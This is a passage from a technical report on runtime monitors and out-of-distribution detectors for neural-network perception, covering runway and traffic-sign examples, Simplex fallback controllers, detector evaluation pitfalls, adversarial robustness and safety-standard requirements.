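However, the last column makes the result look much weaker. The network was wrong on 20% of all images, so it would also be wrong on 20% of the images that a monitor rejected at random. The monitors for operating conditions and image properties barely beat that. All three monitors together rejected 40.8% of images and reduced the residual hazard to 0.105. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced it to 0.120, which is not much worse. Among accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Monitors that reject almost at random rarely overlap much, so their gains nearly add up even though they aren't good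 at finding errors.

The monitor for operating conditions is also meant to enforce the approach path, but it checked only part of the operational design domain (ODD). The specification requires clear daylight and an unobstructed runway, but the data did not record the weather.

### What zero residual hazard can hide

In a second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images in five ways at three levels of severity. The operating-conditions monitor could not detect these corruptions because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same. The table shows some of the results for the image monitor alone.

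| Images | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 99.8% |
| Gaussian noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 100% |
| Brightness, severe | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 100% |
| Defocus blur, severe | 0.616 | 0.000 | 0.384 | 100% |
| Fog, severe | 0.281 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 94.7% |
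| Frosted blur, medium | 0.060 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 19.4% |
| Frosted blur, severe | 0.284 | 0.124 | 0.433 | 71.7% |

The monitor achieved zero residual hazard by rejecting all or nearly all images. With mild noise, the classifier still labeled 68% of images correctly, and the monitor rejected almost all of those too. SPROUT's zero residual hazard on the network data was far more useful, because the number of rejections almost matched the number of errors.

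Dario and colleagues accept these high rejection rates because such corruption is rare. That is reasonable for a failing camera, but fog can last for a whole approach, and the aircraft would then have almost no results from the network. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected about the same share of images as it did without corruption, evidently because the four image properties it uses changed too little.

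### When the monitor fails with the classifier

A monitor that uses the classifier's own features can fail on the same inputs as the classifier. On the runway images with severe noise, the classifier was wrong on 81.6% of images. The feature monitor rejected about 6% of the wrong results and 46% of the right ones, for a safety gain of only 0.047. It did better on very bright images, where it rejected about a third of the errors.

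One likely reason is that the monitor checks features only for the boxes the network draws. If noise hides the runway completely, the network draws no box and the monitor has nothing to check. The noise may also have distorted the features without pushing them outside their recorded ranges. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out damaged images first and using the feature monitor on the rest.

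Models that look separate can also share causes of failure. Khokhar and colleagues measured "double faults", the share of inputs on which two designs both accept a wrong label. Two designs built on InceptionV3, one with an output check and one with a safety wrapper, accepted wrong labels on 6.5% and 6.4% of images. Their double-fault rate was about 6%, so nearly all their errors occurred on the same images.

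A design based on DenseNet accepted wrong labels on 5.1% of images, and one based on AlexNet on 5.6%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.3% of images, but both were wrong on about 4%. Both networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet and then trained on the same images. Some images are probably also hard for any network. A vote between such networks therefore removes far fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent.

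A check that works differently is more likely to fail at different times. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compared two monitors for a language model. One used the model's internal features and had a false alarm rate of 1% on familiar text and 3% to 4% on unfamiliar kinds. The other, a hand-written sentence parser, had no false alarms on either. Raising an alarm only when both monitors agreed eliminated the false alarms and missed no real cases in that test. But the parser alone also had no false alarms, and nobody can write an equally simple rule for recognising a stop sign in a photograph.

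### A simple controller in reserve

Another design, called a Simplex architecture, leaves the neural network in control most of the time and keeps a simpler controller ready to replace it. Its monitor can check whether the machine is approaching a dangerous state without having to decide whether the network's output is correct.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two examples in which the neural network ran on one part of a chip and the monitor and simple controller ran on another. A small control program kept the two parts separate so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side would not stop the safety functions.

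In one example, the system balanced an upright pendulum. Nesti and colleagues estimated that the simple controller could still recover from any state where xᵀPx < 1. Here x holds the pendulum's angles and speeds, and the matrix P sets the shape of this region. The simple controller takes over when the value reaches 1. The estimate was cautious, and they found no unrecoverable state inside the region when they simulated slightly altered pendulums. However, the network could in principle push the pendulum out of the region between two checks. A full guarantee would require predicting the next state, which they left out because computing time was limited.

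The other example was a small rover driving along corridors. Its monitor ignores the camera and uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor limits the rover's speed as an obstacle gets closer and stops it at the shortest distance. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. It did not need to recognise the box, so the result didn't depend on whether a network had been trained on cardboard boxes.

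The rover's monitor still relies on the same lidar as the network, which steers using the lidar's distance readings. The camera only reads a code at the end of the course. If the lidar showed a clear corridor where there was a wall, it would mislead both the monitor and the network.

The traffic-sign car is harder to protect in this way because it can't read a sign from distances alone. A map with GPS could be a more independent check, since fog and stickers don't affect it. It could show that a junction has a stop sign even if the classifier mistakes the sign for an advertising board. It would not help with a temporary sign that roadworkers put up that morning, and an error in the car's position could make the system match a correctly mapped sign to the wrong road.

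### Delay

A correct rejection is useless if it comes too late for the car to brake gently. *ReAP* (2026) timed nine monitors, or parts of monitors, for a robot whose controlling network took 67 milliseconds, and found times between 10 and 776 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers nearly 11 metres in 776 milliseconds. Slower monitors were not reliably more accurate. One that took 224 milliseconds had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) of 55% to 72% on three tasks. ReAP's own monitor reached 71% to 90%, and the slower of its two parts took 81 milliseconds.

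Monitors that use internal values can be fast. The one in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) takes 15 milliseconds per image, a small part of the 100 milliseconds between frames at ten frames a second.

The arrangement of the models also affects delay. Voting models can run at the same time if the hardware allows it, so the delay depends on the slowest model. Recovery blocks run in sequence, so each additional model adds to the delay. Most signs might need only one model, but a difficult sign could go through four. If each model takes 30 milliseconds, that sign would take 120 milliseconds, longer than the gap between frames. Developers should design for this longest time, because difficult signs are the ones that take it.

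The system also needs a rule for results that arrive late. In the pendulum experiment, the network took between 0.3 and 4.0 milliseconds to receive a measurement and return a command, with a limit of 4 milliseconds. The monitor checked for a fresh command every 2 milliseconds. The equivalent in the car is a watchdog timer that treats a late label as a rejection.

An early warning helps only if the system can respond usefully to it. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that tests should measure usable lead time as well as false alarms and misses. It also points out that repeating or aborting an action does not recover the robot's task. For a stop sign, the lead time therefore has to cover both the detector's delay and the fallback, such as slowing down and taking another look.

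### Repeated rejections

If the fallback starts at every rejection and ends at the next accepted frame, the car may brake and accelerate several times while approaching a single sign. Nesti and colleagues avoided such switching by using two limits. Their simple controller takes over when the pendulum's instability value reaches 1 and hands back control only when the value falls below 0.1. The car could start slowing after three rejected frames in a row and resume its speed only after ten accepted ones.

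Waiting for three rejections in a row reduces false alarms. If the detector rejects 5% of frames independently, a run of three occurs on average once in about 8,400 frames, or 14 minutes at ten frames a second with signs always in view. The wait adds a delay of two frames, or almost three metres at 50 km/h. As with missed signs, real rejections often repeat from frame to frame, so a defaced sign will still trigger the fallback.

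Rejections of several different signs in a row suggest a common cause. If the classifier falsely rejects 5% of familiar signs and these errors are independent, the chance of it rejecting five familiar signs in a row is about one in three million. A dirty lens, dense fog or a new country is a much more likely explanation. Khokhar and colleagues describe a similar rule in railway systems. If a component sends nothing for many cycles, the system treats it as faulty and moves to a safe state. After several rejections in a row, the car could stop relying on the classifier and use the map or ask the driver to take over.

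### When the fallback is dangerous

A rejection replaces the risk of a wrong result with the risk of the fallback. Suppose an average rejection causes r times as much harm as an accepted error. With all three runway monitors, the total harm is 0.105 + 0.408r, compared with 0.202 without them. The monitors reduce harm only if r is below 0.097 / 0.408 = 0.24. They make the approach less safe if breaking off a landing or relying on another instrument is more than about a quarter as dangerous as using a wrong runway position.

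This limit is the share of errors among rejections, so developers can calculate it for any design. It is 0.38 for the feature monitor alone and 0.72 for the illustrative traffic-sign detector. However, the limit is an average, and r can be much higher on a busy motorway than on an empty street.

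## Testing for the known ways rejection fails

Developers have to measure error and rejection rates to know whether a monitor reduces harm, and a careless test can give the wrong rates. They may score the detector on the wrong task, retrain the network after the test, or choose unknowns that are too easy to spot. A test plan for the traffic-sign car could look like this, with illustrative pass marks.

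| What can go wrong | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds strange signs but accepts familiar ones that the classifier misreads | Count every wrong label the system accepts, on familiar and unfamiliar images | At most 1% of accepted labels are wrong |
| Retraining changes the detector | Repeat the whole test on several training runs and after each update | Every run rejects at least 80% of unknown signs and at most 1% of familiar ones |
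| The detector has only learned one set of outliers | Tune it on one collection of unknowns and test it on others | It rejects at least 80% of every collection |
| Some "unknown" test images show known signs | Have a person check a random sample | No known signs among 400 images |
| Someone alters an image to fool the detector | Search for small changes that make unknown signs look familiar | No fixed mark; report results before and after the changes |

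### Familiar signs that the classifier misreads

A detector can separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones perfectly and still accept every familiar input that the classifier misclassifies. Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters. They paired each of three image datasets with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with known images whose brightness, blur or pixelation had been changed, and three with images deliberately altered to cause errors. They tested two network designs on each pairing, for a total of 54 scenarios.

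One study simulated a perfect OOD detector by telling it whether each image was unfamiliar, then counted how many of the classifier's errors it rejected. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median share of errors rejected was below 93%, so more than 7% of the errors got through in at least half of them. It missed more errors in the other scenarios, where it also rejected many correct labels.

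The 7% depends on the share of unknown signs in the test. In the illustrative set of 1,000 signs, the classifier misclassifies 27 of the 900 familiar ones, so a perfect detector of unknown signs would catch 100 of 127 errors, or 79%. If 100 signs in 10,000 were unknown, the same error rate would produce 297 errors on familiar signs, and the detector would catch 100 of 397, or 25%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the two ways of scoring ranked them differently. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, accepts an input only if its features fall within boxes that enclose the training features. It clearly caught the largest share of classifier errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who relied on the usual OOD scores could therefore choose the wrong monitor.

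Later work has adopted Guérin and colleagues' advice to score monitors on the classifier's mistakes. In its experiments, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones, whatever their source. In 2026, Dario and colleagues described OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors.

One easy remedy is to leave out misclassified training images when fitting the monitor, because they tend to be outliers that stretch its boxes. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out slightly raised the average share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box, from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of rejections that were justified.

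A good objection to counting only mistakes is that a measured error rate no longer predicts performance once inputs come from a different distribution, as Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) point out in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. Suppose the car reads a stop sign correctly through a cracked lens, and no test image was taken through one. If only mistakes count, rejecting that image is scored as an error by the monitor. But the developers had no evidence that the label would be right, and the next label may be wrong.

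The two positions are easier to reconcile when developers can test the condition. If the classifier reads 300 independent images of signs in thick fog without an error, they can be 95% confident that its error rate in such fog is below 1%. Rejecting a correct reading in such fog then just discards a useful result. In untested conditions, unfamiliarity may be the only warning of an error, so a rejection is reasonable even if the label happens to be right. The car's developers should therefore use accepted errors as the main score and set a separate requirement for rejecting inputs from untested conditions.

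### Detectors that change when the network changes

Two networks with the same accuracy can have different internal features and logits, so a detector built on those values may work well on one network and badly on the other.

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. They saved each network every ten passes, plus its most accurate version, which gave 21 versions of each. They tested three detectors on every version: maximum softmax probability, ODIN, and OpenMax, which adjusts the outputs to include a probability for an unknown class.

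On unfamiliar photographs, detection improved roughly in line with the classifier's accuracy. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) had seen the same trend in a smaller study with two detectors and two networks. But among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by up to 10% on photographs and 20% on house numbers. Poor tuning can't fully explain this, because results also varied for the maximum-probability detector, which has no parameters to tune.

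The table shows the AUROC of the maximum-probability detector on the most accurate version of each network.

| Network | Unfamiliar photographs | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 86.7% | 95.3% | 99.0% |
| VGG16 | 84.9% | 89.3% | 33.0% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 87.6% | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 86.5% | 89.5% | 83.8% |

On VGG16, the detector usually scored random noise as more familiar than real photographs. It did not fail this way on earlier versions of VGG16 with accuracies of 85% to 92%, so the further training that improved the classifier also made the detector much worse.

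These were saved stages of single training runs, not repeated runs from different random starting weights. The comparison of near-equal versions also seems to pool different network designs, so the 10% and 20% may overstate the effect of a slight change to one network. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) give more direct evidence about training in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. They found that two methods for training detectors to resist deliberate changes gave inconsistent results and sometimes produced almost no resistance.

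Lee and Kang's 2026 tests of the energy score also showed that detection depends heavily on the network. A network's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a detector will work with it. Shafaei and colleagues found that three of their detectors worked better with VGG16 than with ResNet-50, even though the ResNet networks were better classifiers.

The car's developers should therefore train the same design several times from different random starts and run the full detector test on each. Five runs give only a rough idea of the worst case, since a sixth has a one-in-six chance of being worse than all of them. Every car will run one fixed set of weights, so those weights have to pass the test. The other runs show how much the next update could change the detector. After any update, the developers need to set the thresholds again and repeat the test, even if accuracy is unchanged.

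Henriksson and colleagues suggest combining several networks to get steadier results, but they did not test this. It would also multiply the computation required. In Shafaei and colleagues' tests, a detector that averaged five networks did worse than a simpler score from a single network.

### Detectors that have only learned one set of outliers

As with reject examples, developers have to test a fitted detector on kinds of outlier that they did not use to fit it. Shafaei and colleagues designed a procedure called OD-test for this, using three datasets:

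1. Train the classifier on the familiar dataset.
2. Fit the detector, or just its threshold, to separate that dataset from one collection of outliers.
3. Measure its accuracy on new familiar images and a different collection of outliers.

They repeated this for every suitable combination, 308 for each method, and compared the results with 46 ordinary tests that used only two datasets. Familiar and unfamiliar images counted equally, so guessing would score 50%.

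A binary classifier trained to separate familiar images from outliers was almost perfect in the two-dataset tests, but its accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset. Methods with more freedom to fit the outliers generally lost the most. ODIN, which has only a few settings, did best on larger and more varied images, but its average was still below 80%.

The binary classifier's result seems to support Shafaei and colleagues' assumption that a reliable "none" class is unworkable in practice, but that classifier had trained on only one collection of outliers at a time. Later work used large and varied reject sets and got much better results on unfamiliar datasets, so the 68% is mainly a warning about narrow reject sets. The problem remains, though, as Lee and Kang's fitted linear score from 2026 also did much worse on an outlier dataset it had not seen.

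For the car, the developers might gather five collections: signs from two foreign countries, advertising boards, pictures on lorries, and damaged images. Tuning the detector on each one and testing it on the other four gives 20 results. They should report the worst result as well as the average, because a good average can hide a collection that the detector nearly always accepts. The results still give little evidence about unknowns that resemble none of the five collections.

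### Test images with the wrong label

If an "unknown" test set contains known objects, the test penalises a detector for accepting them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked for known objects in 400 random images from each of the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k, ignoring unclear cases.

| Outlier set | Images containing a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
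| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping categories, such as the hayfield class in Places and the hay class in ImageNet-1k. Others come from objects that happen to be in the picture, like a zebra in a Textures image labeled "striped".

Such errors can make an excellent detector score poorly. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of images with known objects and rejects all others. On Species, it would accept about 54% of the images labelled unknown (0.57 × 0.95), all of which actually contain known objects.

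Out-of-distribution test images that also contain a known class can favour weaker networks. One such image shows a flying fox, which is an unknown class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges, and this counted as a false acceptance. A weaker one labelled the image "squirrel monkey", but with such low confidence that it was scored as correctly rejecting the image.

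Removing the contaminated images more than halved the measured false acceptance rate in some cases, and also widened the gap between detectors. On the Species dataset, the rate fell by 25.6% for the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2% for a Mahalanobis detector. ReAct's original tests on ImageNet-1k included Places and Textures, so the false acceptance rates reported there are probably too high.

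Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, to provide a clean test. They inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the 1,000 known classes, and dropped anything ambiguous. Many detectors did not consistently outperform the maximum softmax probability on NINCO.

NINCO also comes with synthetic "unit tests", which are images unlike any real photograph, such as those a failing camera might produce. Many detectors, including some that did well on natural images, struggled with these supposedly easy ones. Newer work has started to use cleaner test sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, another hand-selected set, with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

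The opposite mistake is to include an unknown object in the familiar test set, so that a correct rejection counts as a false one. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 mislabelled images among ImageNet-1k's 50,000 validation images, or 1.3%. That error rate would matter little in a test that allows 5% false rejections, but it could decide whether a detector meets a 1% limit.

Bitterwolf and colleagues see no way to build a clean and difficult test set without checking it by hand, because an automatic filter would already have to solve the problem the set is meant to test. Checking the car's test set is easier because the checker has to remember only 43 sign types. If a random sample of 400 "unknown" images contains no known signs, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of the whole set are known signs. They should also add simple synthetic images, such as a black frame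 or plain stripes.

### Deliberate changes to an image

An attacker who wants the car to act on a fake sign could look for small changes that make the sign seem familiar to the detector. The detector's score depends on many pixels, so tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction can have a large combined effect, even if a person can't see them. The same approach can make a real stop sign seem unfamiliar to the detector, so that the car rejects it.

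To test for this, developers set a maximum size for the changes and use several methods to search for ones that mislead the detector, including some methods designed for that detector. They then measure how well the detector performs on the most misleading version they found of each unknown image. A poor result proves that the detector is weak, but a good one may only mean that the search missed changes that would fool it.

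Meinke and colleagues ran such a test on CIFAR-10 networks, using house numbers as the unknowns and letting each pixel change by at most 1% of the full brightness range. The last column gives the AUROC that is mathematically guaranteed against any change within that limit.

| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, unchanged images | AUROC, altered unknowns | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
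| Ordinary classifier | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

An AUROC near zero means that the detector rated almost every altered house number as more familiar than the real CIFAR-10 images. ACET and ATOM train on altered images to resist such changes, and they seemed much more robust in earlier tests. Meinke and colleagues got these lower figures with better methods of searching for alterations that fool the detector.

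GOOD and ProoD are certified defences, which calculate an upper limit on how familiar an image can look after any permitted change. Both pass ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose one unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, and the permitted changes let a vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.9 and 1.9. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for the final score. The ranges tend to become too wide in deep networks, because the calculation ignores how the units' values depend on one another.

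GOOD certifies the classifier itself, which therefore has to be fairly shallow. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), which introduced GOOD, reports almost no loss of accuracy. But when Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD, their version was more than seven percentage points less accurate than an ordinary classifier, and on CIFAR-100 they could not get its accuracy above 25%.

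ProoD avoids this loss by certifying a small, separate network that estimates p(in | x), the probability that an image x is familiar. ProoD multiplies a normal classifier's probabilities by p(in | x) and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the K classes. Uniform-output training is meant to produce the same mixture.

If p(in | x) cannot exceed 0.2 for any permitted version of an image, then no class probability can exceed 0.2 + 0.8/K. With 43 sign types, the limit is about 22%, however badly the changes mislead the main classifier. ProoD's design also prevents high confidence on inputs far from the training data.

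ProoD's guarantee is still weak. An AUROC of 53.3% means the detector is guaranteed to rank only slightly more than half of the pairs correctly. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the figure was 19.7%. At the usual threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, no method in the study could guarantee a useful limit on false acceptances. The proof also covers only tiny changes, so it would not apply to a sticker on a sign. Nor does it cover changes that make a familiar sign look unfamiliar.

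Other defences work with existing networks. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to certify detection for any network design without further training. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, a detector that adds random noise to several copies of an image and scores each copy. ROSS uses the median score and how much the scores vary, because scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more. It gives a familiar-looking image a bonus if its scores are stable.

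ROSS resists changes in both directions and beat earlier methods by up to 40 AUROC points under attack. More noise makes it more resistant but lowers its performance on unaltered images. It also runs the network once per noisy copy, 25 times in one example. Its resistance has been shown in experiments but not proved, so a better search for such changes might still defeat it.

Two papers confirm that ordinary tests can miss this weakness. *RODEO* (2025) reports an existing detector that scored 86.5% on unaltered images and 0.3% on altered ones. When the known data came from a single class, RODEO's method averaged 83.7% on unaltered images and 63.5% on altered ones. *HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example to argue that making the classifier resistant to alterations does not protect the detector. To protect it, training also has to include altered versions of both familiar examples and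 outliers.

For the car, the developers should report detection rates before and after the changes, and the largest change they tested. An independent check against a map would also add some protection.

### What no detector can learn

Even a perfect test plan doesn't establish whether a good detector exists for the unknowns in question. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this problem mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They define detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error as its training set grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

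They proved that this is impossible if any combination is allowed, because known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose 20% of known signs and 20% of unknown signs are so weathered that only a red ring remains, and the two kinds look identical. If one sign in ten is unknown, accepting these images causes errors on 2% of all inputs, while rejecting them causes errors on 18%. If nine in ten are unknown, the figures are reversed. The training data contain no unknown signs, so they are the same in both cases. Whichever rule the algorithm learns, its error rate will be 16 percentage points higher than the best rule's in one of the cases, and more training data won't help.

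Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable under three further conditions:

- The set of possible classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many inputs they can label in every possible way. Networks of a fixed size usually do.
- For every input, at least one of the classifiers rejects it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a classifier can accept.

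A finite training set always leaves gaps between its examples, and nothing in the data shows whether a gap belongs to a known sign or an unknown one.

When in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this helps little in practice. The number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images has about 7,400 digits, and the theorem does not guarantee good results from a training set of realistic size.

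In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguished two definitions of learnability. The stronger requires that a fixed number of examples be enough for a given accuracy, while the weaker lets that number depend on the unknown distribution, possibly with no upper limit. They disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that a lack of overlap between in-distribution and OOD data does not guarantee learnability, even under the weaker definition. They also found several assumptions that make detection learnable.

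| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Learnable? | With a fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| They are always more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the known inputs form a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
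| The same, and the known inputs also have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

Suppose every unknown input is more than τ away from every known input, and a detector accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This nearest-neighbour detector, with k = 1, never makes a false acceptance, and its false rejections become rarer as the training set fills the known region. But the number of examples it needs can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. A region 10τ wide in each direction contains 100 cells of side τ in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions.

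These results are consistent with the good scores detectors get on plants or house numbers. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a clear separation between known and unknown. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

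They also give a condition that developers can turn into a test. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of known inputs, such as a few fixed datasets, detection is learnable if and only if a single classifier can be close to the best for both the known inputs and all the unknowns that may occur with them. The car's developers can look for one detector and threshold that reject at least 80% of every collection of unknowns and no more than 1% of familiar signs. If they can't find one, they may need better features, a narrower operational design domain or a fallback that tolerates more rejections. Finding one shows only that they can meet both requirements for the unknowns they collected.

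## Arguing that rejection makes the system safer

A detector passes its test if it rejects at least 80% of every collection of unknowns and no more than 1% of familiar signs. The car's safety also depends on how often unknown signs appear, how often the classifier misreads familiar ones, and what the car does after a rejection. Developers combine these facts in a safety argument, which is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. Showing an improvement is not enough, because if the risk was ten times the acceptable level, a detector that halves it still leaves it five times too high.

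### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

For road vehicles, the main source of requirements is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, the specification that Hawkins applies to UK traffic signs. Developers must define sufficient architectural or development measures, or both, to ensure that the AI components meet their safety requirements and to reduce the risk from the errors those components still make. They must then argue that the chosen combination is effective. Separate test reports on the reject class and the detector would not show this, since the two might catch the same errors.

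Some of the other requirements Hawkins lists also affect rejection. Developers must tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle about any safety requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, or meets for only part of its inputs. Every test case for a component needs pass and fail criteria. Developers must also evaluate differences between the computer they develop on and the one in the car. Lower-precision arithmetic on the car's chip, for example, could shift a detector's scores slightly and move some signs across the threshold.

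The specification sets no maximum false acceptance rate. ISO explains in the introduction that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on products or processes. The specification instead offers principles for building an argument specific to each project. It also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so a detector that is itself a neural network needs its own safety requirements and evidence.

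An annex to the August 2024 draft (ISO, 2024) contains an example argument with "assurance claim points", where developers add a further argument to increase confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. If the car's argument assumes that 1% of boxed images show something unknown, the developers could support that assumption with counts from recorded drives.

The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network of safety engineers, is more explicit about unfamiliar inputs. One of its objectives is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated" (SCSC, 2022). The club applies this objective to the system's architecture, which is meant to tolerate faults, and deals separately with preventing faults in the software and hardware. The car can meet the objective by rejecting a strange sign or by reading it correctly. The club admits that its objectives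 have a stronger basis in theory than in practice.

### Standards still in preparation

ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, a decision dated 10 February 2026. In 2026 it also registered the first two parts of a successor. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for machine learning. Two related ISO projects began in June 2026. One applies the current specification to automotive use cases. The other, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, may eventually give developers common measures to report.

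Aviation's first standard on machine learning is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing it, gave a target date of June 2026 in an August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists a target date of 31 December 2026.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act. It opened the proposal for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

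ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes risk factors and methods that apply across industries. ISO/IEC is also preparing a specification that will set requirements, TS 22440. The comment period for the part containing its examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026. According to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the requirements will cover using conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI. A map check behind the traffic-sign classifier would be one such function.

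For now, the car's developers have to derive their own pass marks from the hazards and defend them. They should also record which hazard each pass mark comes from, so they can reuse the work when the revised standards come out.

### Four kinds of evidence

Safety engineers in automated driving sort the evidence for a machine-learning component into four kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Example for the traffic-sign car | Main weakness |
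|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rates | Share of stop signs missed in an independent test | Tests cover a tiny part of the possible inputs |
| Tests for particular weaknesses | Accuracy in fog, glare and blur; confidence on wrong labels | Covers only the weaknesses that somebody thought of |
| Effect of measures during development | Errors with and without the reject class; contents of the reject set | The link to safety is often indirect |
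| Effect of measures in operation | Share of wrong labels that the detector rejects | Depends on the unknowns in the test |

Small changes to an image can change a network's output abruptly, so a correct reading of one faded sign is weak evidence that the network will read a slightly more faded one correctly. A measured failure rate is therefore not enough by itself. Tests for particular weaknesses help developers judge how far they can extend it to other inputs.

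The argument for an OOD detector needs two pieces of evidence: a report of tests that measure how well the detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and a demonstration that the data used to train and test it are sufficient.

Developers can easily neglect the data. Rejecting 99% of 20,000 plant photographs is an excellent result, but it does not measure whether a detector rejects foreign speed limit signs. For the car, sufficient data would include every known sign type in every condition the operational design domain (ODD) allows, and several kinds of unknown that were not used to fit the detector. Someone must also check the labels. If the detector relies on the classifier's uncertainty, the developers must test the assumption that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. This assumption failed for the VGG16 network that scored random noise as more familiar than real photographs.

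### The argument for the traffic-sign car

The overall claim is that the risk from misclassified, missed and rejected signs is acceptable within the car's ODD. Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are strict enough | Hazard analysis, with a hazard named for every requirement | The analysts found the hazards that matter |
| The classifier meets them on familiar signs | Independent test images and robustness tests | The test images represent the roads |
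| The detector rejects most unknown signs and few familiar ones | Tests on kinds of unknown kept out of development | Unknowns on the road resemble those in the tests |
| The car responds safely to a rejection | Timing on the car's own computer; trials with other vehicles | Drivers behind have room to react |
| The measures work as a combination | Tests with each measure switched off in turn | The test has a realistic mix of inputs |

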